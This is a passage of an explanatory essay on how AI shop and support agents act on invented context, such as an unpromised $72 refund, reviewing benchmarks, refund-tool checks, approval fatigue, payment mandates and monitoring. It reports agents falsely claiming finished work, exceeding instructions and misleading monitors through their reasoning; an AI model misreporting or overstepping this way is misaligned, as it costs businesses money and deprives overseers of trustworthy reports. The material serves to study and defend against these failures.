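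For now, a consumer's most dependable remedy is often to return the goods. Many shops accept returns, and British law lets people cancel many online purchases within a set period if they change their minds, so the buyer doesn't have to prove that an agent made a mistake. This legal right probably wouldn't cover 72 eggs, because it has exceptions for goods that spoil quickly.

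## How often agents act on invented context in tests

The owner of the chair shop would want to know how often customers will receive a refund that nobody promised them. To measure this, a tester needs to control the message history. She could copy the shop's software, write a message log that contains no promise of a refund, and have a simulated customer send "Following up about my scratched chair" to an agent with a working refund tool. If the agent then refunds $72, it may have acted on an event that never happened.

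The test also needs cases in which the promise is real, because otherwise an agent that never paid anyone would get full marks. The tester has to look at the agent's reasoning, or at least at the reason it gave for the refund, because an agent might also pay $72 after misreading the shop's returns policy, which is a different mistake. Existing tests each do some of this.

### Freezing a risky moment

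MIRAGE-Bench, the 2025 test by Zhang and colleagues, treats hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong ones. Clicking a button that isn't there counts as a hallucination, but opening the wrong page because the agent doesn't know the software doesn't. The test groups hallucinated actions by whether they are unfaithful to the instructions (such as pursuing a wish the user never stated), the history (such as repeating a finished step or ignoring the result of an earlier one) or the observations (such as assuming that a page has changed when it hasn't). The chair refund fits best under history, although the examples in that category mostly involve overlooking real events, not inventing new ones.

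Hallucinations are hard to reproduce because web pages load differently and models make different choices from one run to the next. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran agents through tasks from six existing test environments and looked for steps where a known trap had appeared and the context held enough evidence to avoid it. They saved everything the agent could read at each of these steps, then gave the same text to every model they tested and had it write only the next action. A separate model, o4-mini, scored the reasoning and action, giving 2 points for a faithful response, 1 for an incomplete one and 0 for a hallucination.

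In one test set in a simulated software company, an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked the chief technology officer, Sarah Johnson, to approve taking some code repositories offline for an inspection. When she asked how long it would last, the agent said one to two weeks, though nothing in its context answered that question. In another case, an agent had to message two colleagues, Mike and Mark, about their invalid passwords. It failed to open Mark's chat but carried on as if it had, so it sent Mark's message to Mike.

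The researchers added more of these cases by having o4-mini write unanswerable questions and by showing the agent the same screen again after a click that should have changed it. For three of the models, the table gives the share of frozen moments in which the model hallucinated.

| Trap | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague asks something the agent cannot know | 37.1% | 32.3% | 45.3% |
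| The last action had no effect | 20.5% | 38.5% | 56.4% |
| The goal is impossible | 45.7% | 59.3% | 55.7% |
| The instructions are unclear or misleading | 20.3% | 34.8% | 43.5% |
| The history contains repeated actions | 32.5% | 34.5% | 59.1% |
| The history contains actions marked as errors | 18.5% | 31.1% | 37.1% |
| A pop-up appears | 15.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All traps | 29.0% | 33.9% | 44.2% |

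The first two rows are the most relevant to a shop, because in both the agent invents an answer or event that isn't in its context. Across all 13 models in the published results, the overall rate ranged from 25.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model, which could not complete every case, to 44.2% for Llama. Zhang and colleagues also saw agents invent a user's reply and act on it, as the coding agents did, but none of these rates measures that behaviour separately.

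The figures are high partly because the researchers kept only moments that contained a trap. In ordinary use, an agent that makes something up in response to a third of unanswerable questions might get one such question a week. The scoring is also rough. On a sample of 160 cases, o4-mini agreed with human annotators 75.6% of the time, so a gap of a few points between two models means little.

The test also stops after one action, so it cannot show what an agent would have found by searching, or whether the agent would then have admitted that it could not find the answer. An agent that responds to an unanswerable question by searching therefore gets only 1 point, even though searching the message log is the best thing it could do in the chair shop example.

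### Letting the agent finish the job

Testing an agent at a single moment shows whether it makes a mistake in that situation, but not how often such situations arise in its work. *Agent-Diff* gives agents 224 whole tasks to complete in working copies of Slack, Google Calendar, the file storage service Box and the project management tool Linear. The software records the database before and after each run and lists every entry the agent added, changed or deleted. A run fails if the agent makes any change the task doesn't call for, apart from details such as timestamps. In a shop, this comparison would reveal an unexpected $72 refund even if the agent had done everything else correctly.

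To find causes, the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, one of the nine models under test, read the records of 4,032 runs and label the errors. Of the 3,955 runs with usable labels, 36.8% contained a hallucination. The rate was 12.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 61.7% for Llama 4 Scout.

These percentages combine invented context with other inventions, such as false beliefs about the state of the software, claims about actions that don't appear in the record, and claims to have finished incomplete tasks. Invented values, such as names and account numbers, fall under a separate category, parameter errors, which affected 43.3% of runs. That category also includes real values that the agent used wrongly. The rate for invented context alone is at most 36.8%, but the combined figure doesn't show how much lower it might be.

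Two of the runs show that some inventions are easier to detect than others. Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation, received its identifier, and two steps later used an invented one instead. Slack rejected it because no such channel existed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to create a Box "hub" and put eight files in it. It tried the wrong part of Box's software, got empty responses, and then reported that it had created the hub, added all eight files and checked the result. Someone would have to look in Box to discover that the hub was missing.

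Haiku completed the same task perfectly when it had the relevant documentation. Across all models, hallucinations were 21.2 percentage points less common with documentation. About half the labelled runs came from each condition, so the rate must have fallen from roughly 47% to 26%. The drop supports the view that models often invent what their context leaves out. It also means a single percentage can't describe a model's tendency to hallucinate, because the rate depends heavily on what the harness gives the model to read.

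In *LexAgentHallu*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of models and agent software on 3,414 questions about Chinese law. Their taxonomy has a memory category for forgetting facts from earlier in the interaction, drifting away from the user's question, and misremembering names, sums of money or dates. A separate category, arguably the closer match for an invented promise, covers facts that the agent adds to a case, such as a divorce agreement that isn't in the question.

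Their main results combine both categories with others. Memory errors are grouped with faulty planning and misuse of tools, and between 46.2% and 93.1% of runs had at least one error from this group. At least 89% of runs had a hallucination of some kind. However, the researchers chose many of the questions for their difficulty. For questions with a fixed answer, they kept only those that six other models had failed on all four attempts. They also removed the agents' tools for storing and fetching memories, so the results cover forgetting within a single run, not false notes saved in earlier runs.

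Among runs that reached the right answer to an objective question, an average of 68% still contained a legal error and 37% an error of planning, memory or tool use. A test that compared only outcomes would have passed all these runs. Similarly, if the chair shop's policy allowed 30% off for scratches, a database comparison would approve a refund that the agent based on a promise it had invented. The same agent might then refund 30% for a missing screw, even if the policy didn't allow it.

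### What a memory system keeps

An agent may also get a false promise from its stored memory, which a test can measure separately. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) tests memory systems on long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 simulated people whose jobs, health, friends and tastes change over the years. The shorter version has about 15,000 facts worth remembering and 3,467 questions about them. After each conversation, the researchers check what the memory system saved, whether it updated older entries, and how well GPT-4o answers questions using the entries the memory system retrieves.

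Some of the conversations contain a trap much like the chair case. The assistant mentions something false about the user's past, and the user does not confirm it. A good memory system should ignore the remark. In one example, the assistant said that the user's friends Linda and Mark had been supportive. The user spoke of Linda and Joseph, but the system saved the name Mark.

| Memory system | Real facts saved | False remarks saved | Updates made correctly | Questions answered with wrong or invented facts |
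|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 43.2% | 25.5% | 19.2% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 44.3% | 24.5% | 19.3% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 19.2% | 5.2% | 30.0% |
| MemOS | 74.1% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 15.2% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 48.2% | 16.4% | 22.2% |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3% | 21.9% |

MemOS saved the most real facts and also the most false ones. Memobase ignored four out of five false remarks, but mostly because it saved little overall, and it scored worst on the questions. When the relevant entry was missing, GPT-4o apparently often guessed. Choosing the memory system with the fewest false entries could therefore lead to more false answers.

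The systems changed an entry to something wrong in about 1% of updates or fewer, but failed to make the update at all in 37% to 94% of cases. For example, a shop might withdraw an offer and find that the agent still honours it. MemOS saved more of the false remarks, 71%, in the longer version of the test, which adds unrelated conversation until each user's history reaches about a million tokens.

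Several of the researchers work for MemTensor, whose MemOS scored best on most measures. Its low score for resisting false remarks suggests that they did not design the test to favor it. The test also used GPT-4o, an old model, both to answer the questions and to grade the answers, and a newer model might more often answer that it had no record. But the false remarks enter the memory store before any question is asked, so a better answering model would solve only part of the problem.

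### Refunds, exchanges and eight tries in a row

The best-known tests of customer-service agents belong to the τ-bench family. In the original, *τ-bench* (2024), an agent talks to a customer played by another language model and uses tools to read and change a database. The retail part has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the airline part has 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, according to *CAST* (2026). Seven of the 15 retail tools can change the records. Tasks include returning a delivered order, changing a pending one and cancelling a flight.

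The agent must also follow a policy. Before it exchanges an item, for instance, it must explain the details and get an explicit yes from the customer. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), the agent passes if the final database is identical to the one correct outcome and its messages contain the information the customer needed. An agent that gave an unjustified refund would fail because the databases would differ. But an agent that imagined the customer's yes instead of asking, then made the right exchange, could pass because the database would be the same.

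Since a shop needs an agent that works every time, τ-bench measures success over repeated tries. Its pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k tries at the same task. If the agent has made n tries and c of them succeeded, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. The benchmark averages this over all tasks. An agent that succeeds in seven tries out of eight has a pass^1 of 87.5%, a pass^2 of 21/28, or 75%, and a pass^8 of zero.

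If an agent has a 95% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row (pass^8) is 0.95 to the eighth power, or about 66%. Real tries may not be independent. A second agent that always succeeds at 95% of tasks and always fails at the rest also averages 95% per try, but its pass^8 is 95%. Its owner could find the tasks it fails and pass them to a person. That remedy wouldn't work for the first agent, whose mistakes could occur on any task.

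Later versions add harder settings. *MUA-RL* (2025) explains that τ²-bench has 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too, so the agent has to guide the customer through a repair instead of doing everything itself. *τ³-Bench*, from Sierra, which runs the benchmark and builds customer-service agents, adds spoken conversations and large collections of company documents.

### From 2025 to 2026

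Agents did badly on the airline tasks in 2025. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 14 evaluations that used the same general-purpose agent software. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54% of the tasks, GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30%, and DeepSeek R1 passed 10%.

Faults in the benchmark caused some of those failures. According to Princeton's page for *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 tasks have known faults in their grading or description. The page for *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a version with only the other 26 tasks, says that some answer keys require the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbids it to cancel. An agent that followed the policy would fail those tasks. Opus 4.1's score of 54% means that it passed 27 of the 50 tasks, so it must have passed at least one of the faulty ones.

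Scores in 2026 are much higher. Codesota's *Tau2-Bench*, a table of published results, lists an average of 89.7% for GLM-5 and 88.2% for Step-3.5-Flash. The gain since 2025 is real, but subtracting 54 from 89.7 doesn't give its size, because the newer scores come from a different version of the benchmark and different agent software. Agents did worse on τ-Banking, which requires more reading because they have to find their answers in a bank's documents. Sierra reported that the best agent at the time of Claude Opus 4.7 was about 63 percentage points short of a perfect score, which means it completed about 37% of tasks.

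These scores count every kind of failure. The 10.3% of tasks that GLM-5 failed could include misread policies, wrong products, forgotten requests and faults in the benchmark, as well as any invented promises. The simulated customers also cause errors, and *Lost in Simulation* argues that they are unreliable stand-ins for real ones. A model could improve from 54% to 90% by getting better at airline rules, without remembering conversations any more accurately.

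CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, scores hallucination separately, using tasks that lack a tool or piece of information the agent needs. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in all three tries on 67% of ordinary tasks and 52% of hallucination tasks. Its successor, Opus 4.6, reached 80% on ordinary tasks but only 48% on hallucination tasks. GPT-5 did worse than Opus 4.6 on ordinary tasks, at 66%, but better on hallucination tasks, at 60%. The four-point drop between the two Opus models may be chance, but an agent's score on ordinary tasks clearly doesn't show how it will behave when something is missing.

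In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs. This is good evidence of improvement, but a shop can't use it to estimate how many unintended refunds its agent will issue. Prompts that developers design to provoke a failure, such as Anthropic's requests for work with missing tools or MIRAGE-Bench's frozen moments, will also cause it more often than ordinary customers' requests do.

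A founder of Andon Labs said in June 2026 that the company's shop agents now do about as well as people. He has watched more shop agents at work than almost anyone, and may well see things a benchmark would miss, such as an agent correcting itself the next day. But his comparison covers running a shop as a whole, and an agent could match a human manager's profits by choosing stock better while still inventing more promises. People misremember promises too, but the tests described here don't show how often, because they score agents against a correct answer and not against shop staff doing the same work.

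### The number a shop would need

The chance of a wrongful refund is the product of two factors. MIRAGE-Bench measures something close to the first, reliance on a false premise, but only for old models at moments chosen because they were risky. HaluMem measures how often a false remark gets into a memory system, but not whether an agent later spends money because of it. The τ-bench scores put an upper limit on the chance of a wrongful refund, since an agent that completes 90% of refund tasks can't be issuing refunds based on invented promises in more than 10% of them. None of these benchmarks measures either factor for a current model answering a shop's ordinary email.

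A shop could estimate the product by replaying old customer messages in a copy of its software, but it would need a lot of them. If an agent handles n independent cases without a false refund, the true rate is probably below 3/n (with 95% confidence). After a perfect result on 115 cases, the number of retail tasks in τ-bench, the rate could still be as high as 2.6%. For a shop with 1,000 such messages a year, that would mean 26 false refunds of $72 each, or $1,872. To show that the rate is below one in a thousand, the agent would have to handle about 3,000 cases without a false refund.

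## Checking the premise before the action takes effect

The chair shop may never learn exactly how often its agent invents a promise, but it can require the agent to find each promise in the shop's records before paying. An invented promise would then lead to a failed search instead of a $72 payment.

### Four steps

A premise check goes like this:

1. List the past facts that the action depends on.
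2. For each fact, find a message or record that the model did not write itself.
3. Confirm that the speaker, customer, amount and date match.
4. Act if every fact checks out. If one doesn't, ask the customer or hand the case to an employee.

The $72 refund is justified only if the customer bought a chair for $240, the chair is scratched, someone at the shop promised this customer 30% back, and the shop has not already paid. The order database confirms the price, and the payment records show no earlier refund. For the scratch, the agent has the customer's email and could ask for a photograph. To check the promise, it searches the message log under the customer's account number and finds one message, "Following up about my scratched chair," which the customer wrote and which mentions no offer. The check stops at the second step, before the agent has an amount or a date to compare.

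The shop may still owe the customer something for the scratch, so the agent shouldn't simply refuse. It could write that it can't find an earlier offer and ask whom the customer spoke to and when. That is better than asking "Did we promise you 30%?", which suggests an answer that would get the customer $72.

If the customer names an employee and a day, the agent can search again, but the customer's answer is not a record of a promise. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes a support ticket whose author says that someone on the staff has promised a discount as well as all the money back. If an agent copied this claim into a status update as fact, the next person to read the update would be given a premise that nobody had checked.

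In another of the benchmark's tasks, a customer demands a refund that needs approval from the finance department. In one of the wrong replies, the agent claims to have passed the request on. Agents therefore need to check their premises before sending a message as much as before making a payment. For example, an agent should read the payment record before it writes "we have already refunded you".

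### Looking and acting anyway

Telling an agent to follow these steps doesn't guarantee that it will. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built a test around a very similar rule. If R(a) is the list of facts that an action a requires, then

a is supported ⟺ every fact in R(a) is established before a

A fact counts as established only for the customer or charge it describes. An agent that sees that one charge was $49.99 has not established the amount of a second charge, even if the second was also $49.99. The researchers tested five models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each in two harnesses.

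In tasks that called for a single action, agents that acted did so before they had all the evidence in 37% to 67% of runs, depending on the model and harness. Some of those actions may have been correct anyway, so these are not rates of wrongful refunds. Agents that gathered the evidence first nearly always carried out the action correctly.

The researchers then made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of these tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-Flash still acted about half the time. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, the agent had called the tool that should have returned the record, though it may not have noticed that the record was missing before it acted. An explicit warning that missing evidence does not imply safety made no clear difference. When the requester claimed that someone had already checked the missing record, however, the agents acted in only 14% to 23% of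 runs. Agents seem to be more cautious about a questionable claim than about missing evidence, and an agent that has invented a promise has only the missing evidence to alert it.

### Building the check into the refund tool

The shop can rely less on the agent's diligence by changing the refund tool. Suppose it replaces the free-text reason with the number of a stored promise. Only employees can create these records, from their own accounts. Each record holds the customer's account number, the order, the percentage, an expiry date and a link to the message containing the offer. The software pays only if:

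- the record exists and an employee created it
- its account and order numbers match those in the call
- its percentage of the order price equals the requested amount
- the promise has not expired and nobody has used it before

An agent that has invented the chair promise has no number to enter. If it leaves the field blank or makes up a number, the software finds no record and returns an error explaining what is missing. The agent can then ask the customer or pass the case on.

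*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, notes that most tools check only the form of a call, not the meaning of its values. A promise number lets software look up part of that meaning.

*LedgerAgent* (Uddin, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) tested a more general design. Its harness keeps a ledger of the records the agent has read from the database, and nothing the model writes goes into it. After the agent changes an order, the ledger keeps the old entry until the agent reads the order again. Before any refund or other change, software checks the proposed call against the ledger, using rules such as "the order belongs to this customer". It then allows the call, returns it with an explanation or blocks it.

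In one simulated case, an airline passenger demanded a refund on an uninsured basic-economy ticket after the airline's 24-hour cancellation window had closed. The agent read the reservation, which contained all of this, but still proposed the cancellation, and the software blocked it.

Kimi K2.5 completed 41.2% of retail tasks on all four tries, up from 24.6%, and MiniMax M2.5 completed 21.1%, up from 7.0%. On telecom tasks, however, Kimi K2.5's success rate on a single try fell from 90.8% to 76.5%, and the two other models in the same comparison also did worse. About 70% of the remaining failures were actions the agent should have taken but didn't, often because it transferred the customer to a person at the first complication. A shop that adds such checks should therefore count both the valid refunds its agent fails to pay and the invalid ones it prevents.

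The software also enforces only the rules that developers have written. The ledger would not stop the chair refund unless one of its rules required evidence of a promise. The agent could get around a strict refund tool by issuing a discount code or store credit, so the shop would need the same rule on every tool that gives money away.

### What a real identifier doesn't prove

Suppose a customer has bought two chairs, both scratched, and an employee has promised 30% back on one. If the promise record names the customer but not the order, the agent can apply the refund to the wrong chair. *Finbot* (2026), a system that answers customers' questions about payments, limits such mistakes by having code, rather than the model, set which account and record a search covers. It also checks how the model uses each figure. In one example, a draft reply fails because it gives 200.00 as the refund amount,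 while the record contains that figure as something else.

These checks don't help if the stored promise is false. Suppose the shop also lets the agent create promise records. On Monday it mistakenly saves "30% promised for scratch", and on Thursday it cites that record's number. The software pays because the record exists and every field matches. In the training method *CAST*, a judge counts any value in a tool call as hallucinated if it cannot trace the value to a user's message or a tool's output. This strict rule would catch the invented 30% on Monday, but by Thursday the memory tool would return the same 30% as a tool output, and the rule would accept it. The shop therefore has to keep the agent's entries out of the promise store, or label them and refuse to pay on them.

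Knowing what to do is harder if the agent has already emailed the false offer to the customer. The log then contains a real message from the shop, and the shop may have to honour the offer. The check therefore has to come before the email.

Some checks also need judgement. Simple software might not recognise that "We sometimes give 30% back, I'll ask my manager" is not a promise, so a shop could have a second model read the log. The second model should not rely on the agent's account of what was agreed, because the agent would write the same account whether or not the agreement existed.

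Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a checker for coding agents that follows this principle. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might include a claim that the user "implicitly approved it earlier". It also doesn't read tool results, to keep out planted instructions, so it can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. A refund checker would need its own access to the message log.

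The coding checker missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated a real instruction as permission for the action. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. A refund checker might similarly treat a promise of 30% off for a scratch as permission to refund 30% for a missing screw.

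### When a look-up pays

Suppose that 30% of the promises the agent recalls are false. Paying without checking then risks an average of

0.30 × $72 = $21.60

per refund. A search of the message log might cost about a cent. If it reliably stops false promises, it pays for itself whenever the chance of a false promise is above 0.01/72, or about one in 7,200. Even if the shop would have given the customer half the money anyway, the risk is $10.80, more than a thousand times the cost of the search.

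The search also misses a few real promises, which costs an average of 0.70 × 0.01 × $24, or about 17 cents, with the 99% success rate and $24 of goodwill assumed earlier. That leaves the search worth $21.42 per refund. If the log contains only 60% of real promises, the average loss of goodwill rises to $6.72, still much less than $21.60. The shop could recover some of that goodwill by asking the customer for details instead of refusing.

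A look-up can cost more than it saves when very little is at stake. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly sending a $2 coupon costs a fifth of a cent on average.

### What a person costs, and catches

An employee who earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes to check a refund costs the shop $1 per refund, 100 times as much as the search. For 1,000 refunds, her checks take 50 hours and cost $1,000, compared with $10 for the searches. They would still be worth the money if she caught every false promise, but people who approve one request after another tend to stop reading them.

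According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how well users check them. A research company tested this more directly by replacing one prompt with a clearly dangerous command during the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

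Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had no real projects to protect. A refund is also easier to understand than a computer command. But an employee who caught only 5% of the false promises would save the shop $1.08 per refund (0.05 × $21.60), which barely covers her time.

Other research finds careless approval too. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people approved 40% to 67% of the prompts in which an agent proposed to go beyond its task. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent proceed without asking, and in 31, the prompt hadn't shown what the command would do to the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners,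 suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver. A manager therefore can't conclude from 200 approved refunds in a row that the agent is reliable.

One remedy is to ask people less often. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that software block forbidden actions, allow low-risk ones and send only the rest to a person, taking into account how much damage an action could do and whether anyone could undo it. In the chair shop, the software would pay small refunds that have a valid promise number. The employee would handle harder cases, such as customers who say someone promised them money by phone. On the earlier figures, she would see 307 of every 1,000 cases, and she would have a reason to keep reading them because nearly all would have no promise behind them.

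The person approving the refund should see what the search found, not just the agent's reason for the refund. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of individual permission requests. This may be partly because a plan shows them more of what they are agreeing to, though they may also have stronger opinions about plans. The approval has to come from the person's own account, since an agent can write a "yes" in the conversation.

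### Project Vend's second phase

In the second phase of its office shop, described in December 2025, Anthropic tried records, procedures and a supervisor together. The agent now had a customer relationship management system, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could send payment links to collect money before ordering. When someone requested a new product, its instructions required it to research the price and delivery time before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this procedure among the most effective changes, and the shop largely stopped having loss-making weeks.

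The agent also had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash. After Cash started, discounts fell by about 80% and the shop gave away half as many items. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the shop lost the full revenue from each. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Cash's management.

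Cash ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. If two copies of a model tend to make the same mistake, the second copy's agreement adds little evidence that the first was right.

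In phase two, newer models replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7, the instructions and tools changed, the business opened in new cities, and employees grew tired of haggling. This was not a controlled experiment, so nobody can isolate the effect of any one change. Anthropic also did not report how often the agent invented agreements. The results therefore support records and procedures as ways to run a shop better, but they are only indirect evidence that such measures prevent actions based on false memories.

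### Signed permission to spend

When a customer's agent buys something, the seller needs evidence of what the customer agreed to. Card payments don't routinely carry this information, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026). EMVCo, the technical body behind the EMV card standards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments.

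Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed permissions called mandates. According to *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate proves to the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket of goods, and a payment mandate proves to the payment companies that the agent may pay for that basket. If the user is present, they approve the final basket on a screen that no language model controls. If the user is away, they approve limits in advance, and the agent signs the final purchase with its own digital key. Ordinary software at the merchant checks the signatures and whether the basket fits the limits. Both mandates contain a code computed from the merchant's signed basket, so an agent can't use them for a different basket. The specification is now moving through working groups at FIDO, an industry standards body.

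The mandates protect the purchase from later changes, but the agent writes their contents, and the specification doesn't define how the agent works out what the user wants. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) concludes that valid signatures alone don't ensure that a purchase reflects the user's intent if someone has manipulated the information the agent relied on. A false memory could have the same effect without an attacker. If Matt Smith's shopping agent had used AP2, it could still have added 72 eggs to the basket and asked him to approve it. If he had approved the basket without noticing the eggs, the mandate would have been good evidence that he consented to buying them, even though he didn't want them.

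When a person approves only limits in advance, the agent decides even more on its own. PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out that someone who tells an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice within it. The standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts and halts riskier choices until a person approves them.

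In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) argues that accurate records may not settle a dispute. In his example, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the payment service has the charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction. Luitel proposes that the user approve a structured version of the task before the agent starts, and that every request include a reference to it so that the retailer could check the purchase against it.

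A merchant that required an AP2 mandate would probably have refused to sell the shirt, unless the user had already signed a mandate covering the purchase. The criticism therefore applies most strongly to shops that accept an agent's general access to a customer's account. Luitel also notes that AP2 doesn't specify who bears a loss or how long companies must keep their records. The AI AGENT Act, a bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to record their actions in real time, but it would not expressly require evidence linking different companies' records.

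A mandate that contained his shopping list would have protected Smith better, because the merchant's software could then have rejected anything that wasn't on it. AP2 lets developers define new limits of this kind. The agent would still have had to copy the list from his photo, and Smith would have had to read the copy before signing it.

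## Finding the error after the action

When the chair shop's agent pays $72 because of a promise that was never made, nothing looks wrong. The refund tool reports success and the customer receives a polite note. The reason in the order history, a 30% refund for a scratch, is plausible for that chair. An employee who skims the day's refunds would have no reason to question this one.

A customer who gains from a mistake is unlikely to report it. A shop that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about errors that hurt customers, and might even conclude that its agent is too strict. The shop has to look for errors that favour customers.

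### How Andon Labs watched its agents

In August 2025, Andon Labs described how it oversaw the agents running its vending machines, which had more than 500 users. The network was small enough for employees to check almost every customer interaction on Slack, but nobody could keep up with all the text the agents produced when they reasoned, called tools and messaged each other.

The company therefore ran a set of oversight agents alongside the shop agents. These were language models instructed to look for clear misalignment or obviously harmful content and report it in real time. To save money, the company had them read short windows of messages instead of everything the shop agent could read. The windows overlapped so that a boundary would not separate related neighbouring messages.

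Andon Labs acknowledges that this system lacks context and often cannot verify whether an agent's claim is true. In the chair case, a short window would contain the customer's "Following up" and the agent's note that a refund had been agreed earlier. The window would look the same if an employee had really promised the refund a week before.

To compensate, the company periodically reviewed the agents' past input and output. It exported the history to text files in overlapping chunks, each long enough to fill a reasoning model's context window, and asked the model to look for signs of misbehaviour. If a chunk covered the customer's whole history, the model might find that no promise came before the refund. But the chunk would contain only what the agent had read or written, so the model still couldn't rule out an offer that an employee had made by phone.

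Andon Labs also gave its monitors more text to read. A daily message asked each agent to reflect on its goals and actions. The agents could write notes that the company told them were private, although people and monitors read them. Agents running on reasoning models had to summarise their reasoning, because some models otherwise produced only tool calls. This extra text might reveal a plan to cheat a customer, but it is less likely to expose a false memory, because an agent that mistakes an invented promise for a real one will write about it as real.

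### Matching money to messages

Accountants reconcile a company's books by comparing them with a separate record, such as a bank statement, and investigating whatever doesn't match. A shop can check its agent's actions the same way. Each night, software could list every refund, discount, credit and price change, then look for the order each one concerns and the source that justifies it, such as an employee's message or a rule in the returns policy. The software would flag the $72 refund because it matches an order for a $240 chair but no offer from an employee.

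This is much the same search the agent should have made before paying, and it comes too late to stop the payment. But it covers every action, including any that bypassed the earlier check, and the shop has time to ask its staff whether anyone made an offer by phone.

The software can't count the agent's own messages and notes as sources, or the agent's false claim would justify the refund it led to. It also has to match account and order numbers, since a promise to one Maria Lopez would otherwise justify a refund to the other. Finally, it should look for messages in which the agent says a refund was paid and check that the payment exists. If it started only from payments, it would miss customers whom the agent wrongly sent away without one.

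A shop may think of a rule only after something has gone wrong, and then have to check months of old conversations against it. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing most of the reading in advance. A model reads each agent run once and writes a short factual account of what the agent did, called a ledger, which includes recipients and amounts but no verdict. When the shop adds a rule, a model checks the ledger against it without rereading the run.

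One of their rules forbade sending email to anyone whose address the user had not mentioned, which is similar to checking whether a refund has a source. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a checker gives a run that broke the rule a higher suspicion score than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. A small model scored 0.84 when it read the ledgers and 0.59 when it read the full runs. A model more than twice as large scored 0.63 on the full runs. Checking eight rules with ledgers also took about a fifth as many tokens as checking them with the full runs, including the tokens used to write the ledgers.

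However, the ledgers did badly on rules about the content of messages, and sometimes left out evidence buried in long tool results. The first weakness matters here because the shop needs to know whether an employee's message promised 30% back. A model writing a ledger might also copy the agent's mistake and record that the agent "paid the promised refund". Ledgers therefore seem useful for listing what an agent did, but the shop should look for the promise in the original message log.

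### Reading whole transcripts

A reviewer who reads the whole transcript can notice problems that no matching rule covers, such as an agent that misunderstood the customer's question. Finding where an error began is harder. *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 443 agent runs that had ended in a plausible but wrong result, asking them to identify the step responsible. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the right step 41.1% of the time. On tool-use errors, five commercial models averaged 11.6%, not far above the 7.2% expected from random guessing. Longer runs were also harder, with GPT-5's accuracy falling from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of 11 or more.

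These models were from 2025. The researchers had removed the runs on which four models agreed, so ordinary cases should be easier. People also found the task difficult. The human annotators agreed on the responsible step 77.9% of the time before discussing their disagreements.

The agent's reasoning can also mislead a reviewer. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a model's mistaken premise can persuade a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. A shop might therefore have its reviewer judge the messages and tool calls before reading the agent's explanation of them.

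### Asking the model again

Some methods need no business records, because they test whether the model gives the same answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed an influential version. They sampled ten answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, the semantic entropy is

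H = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

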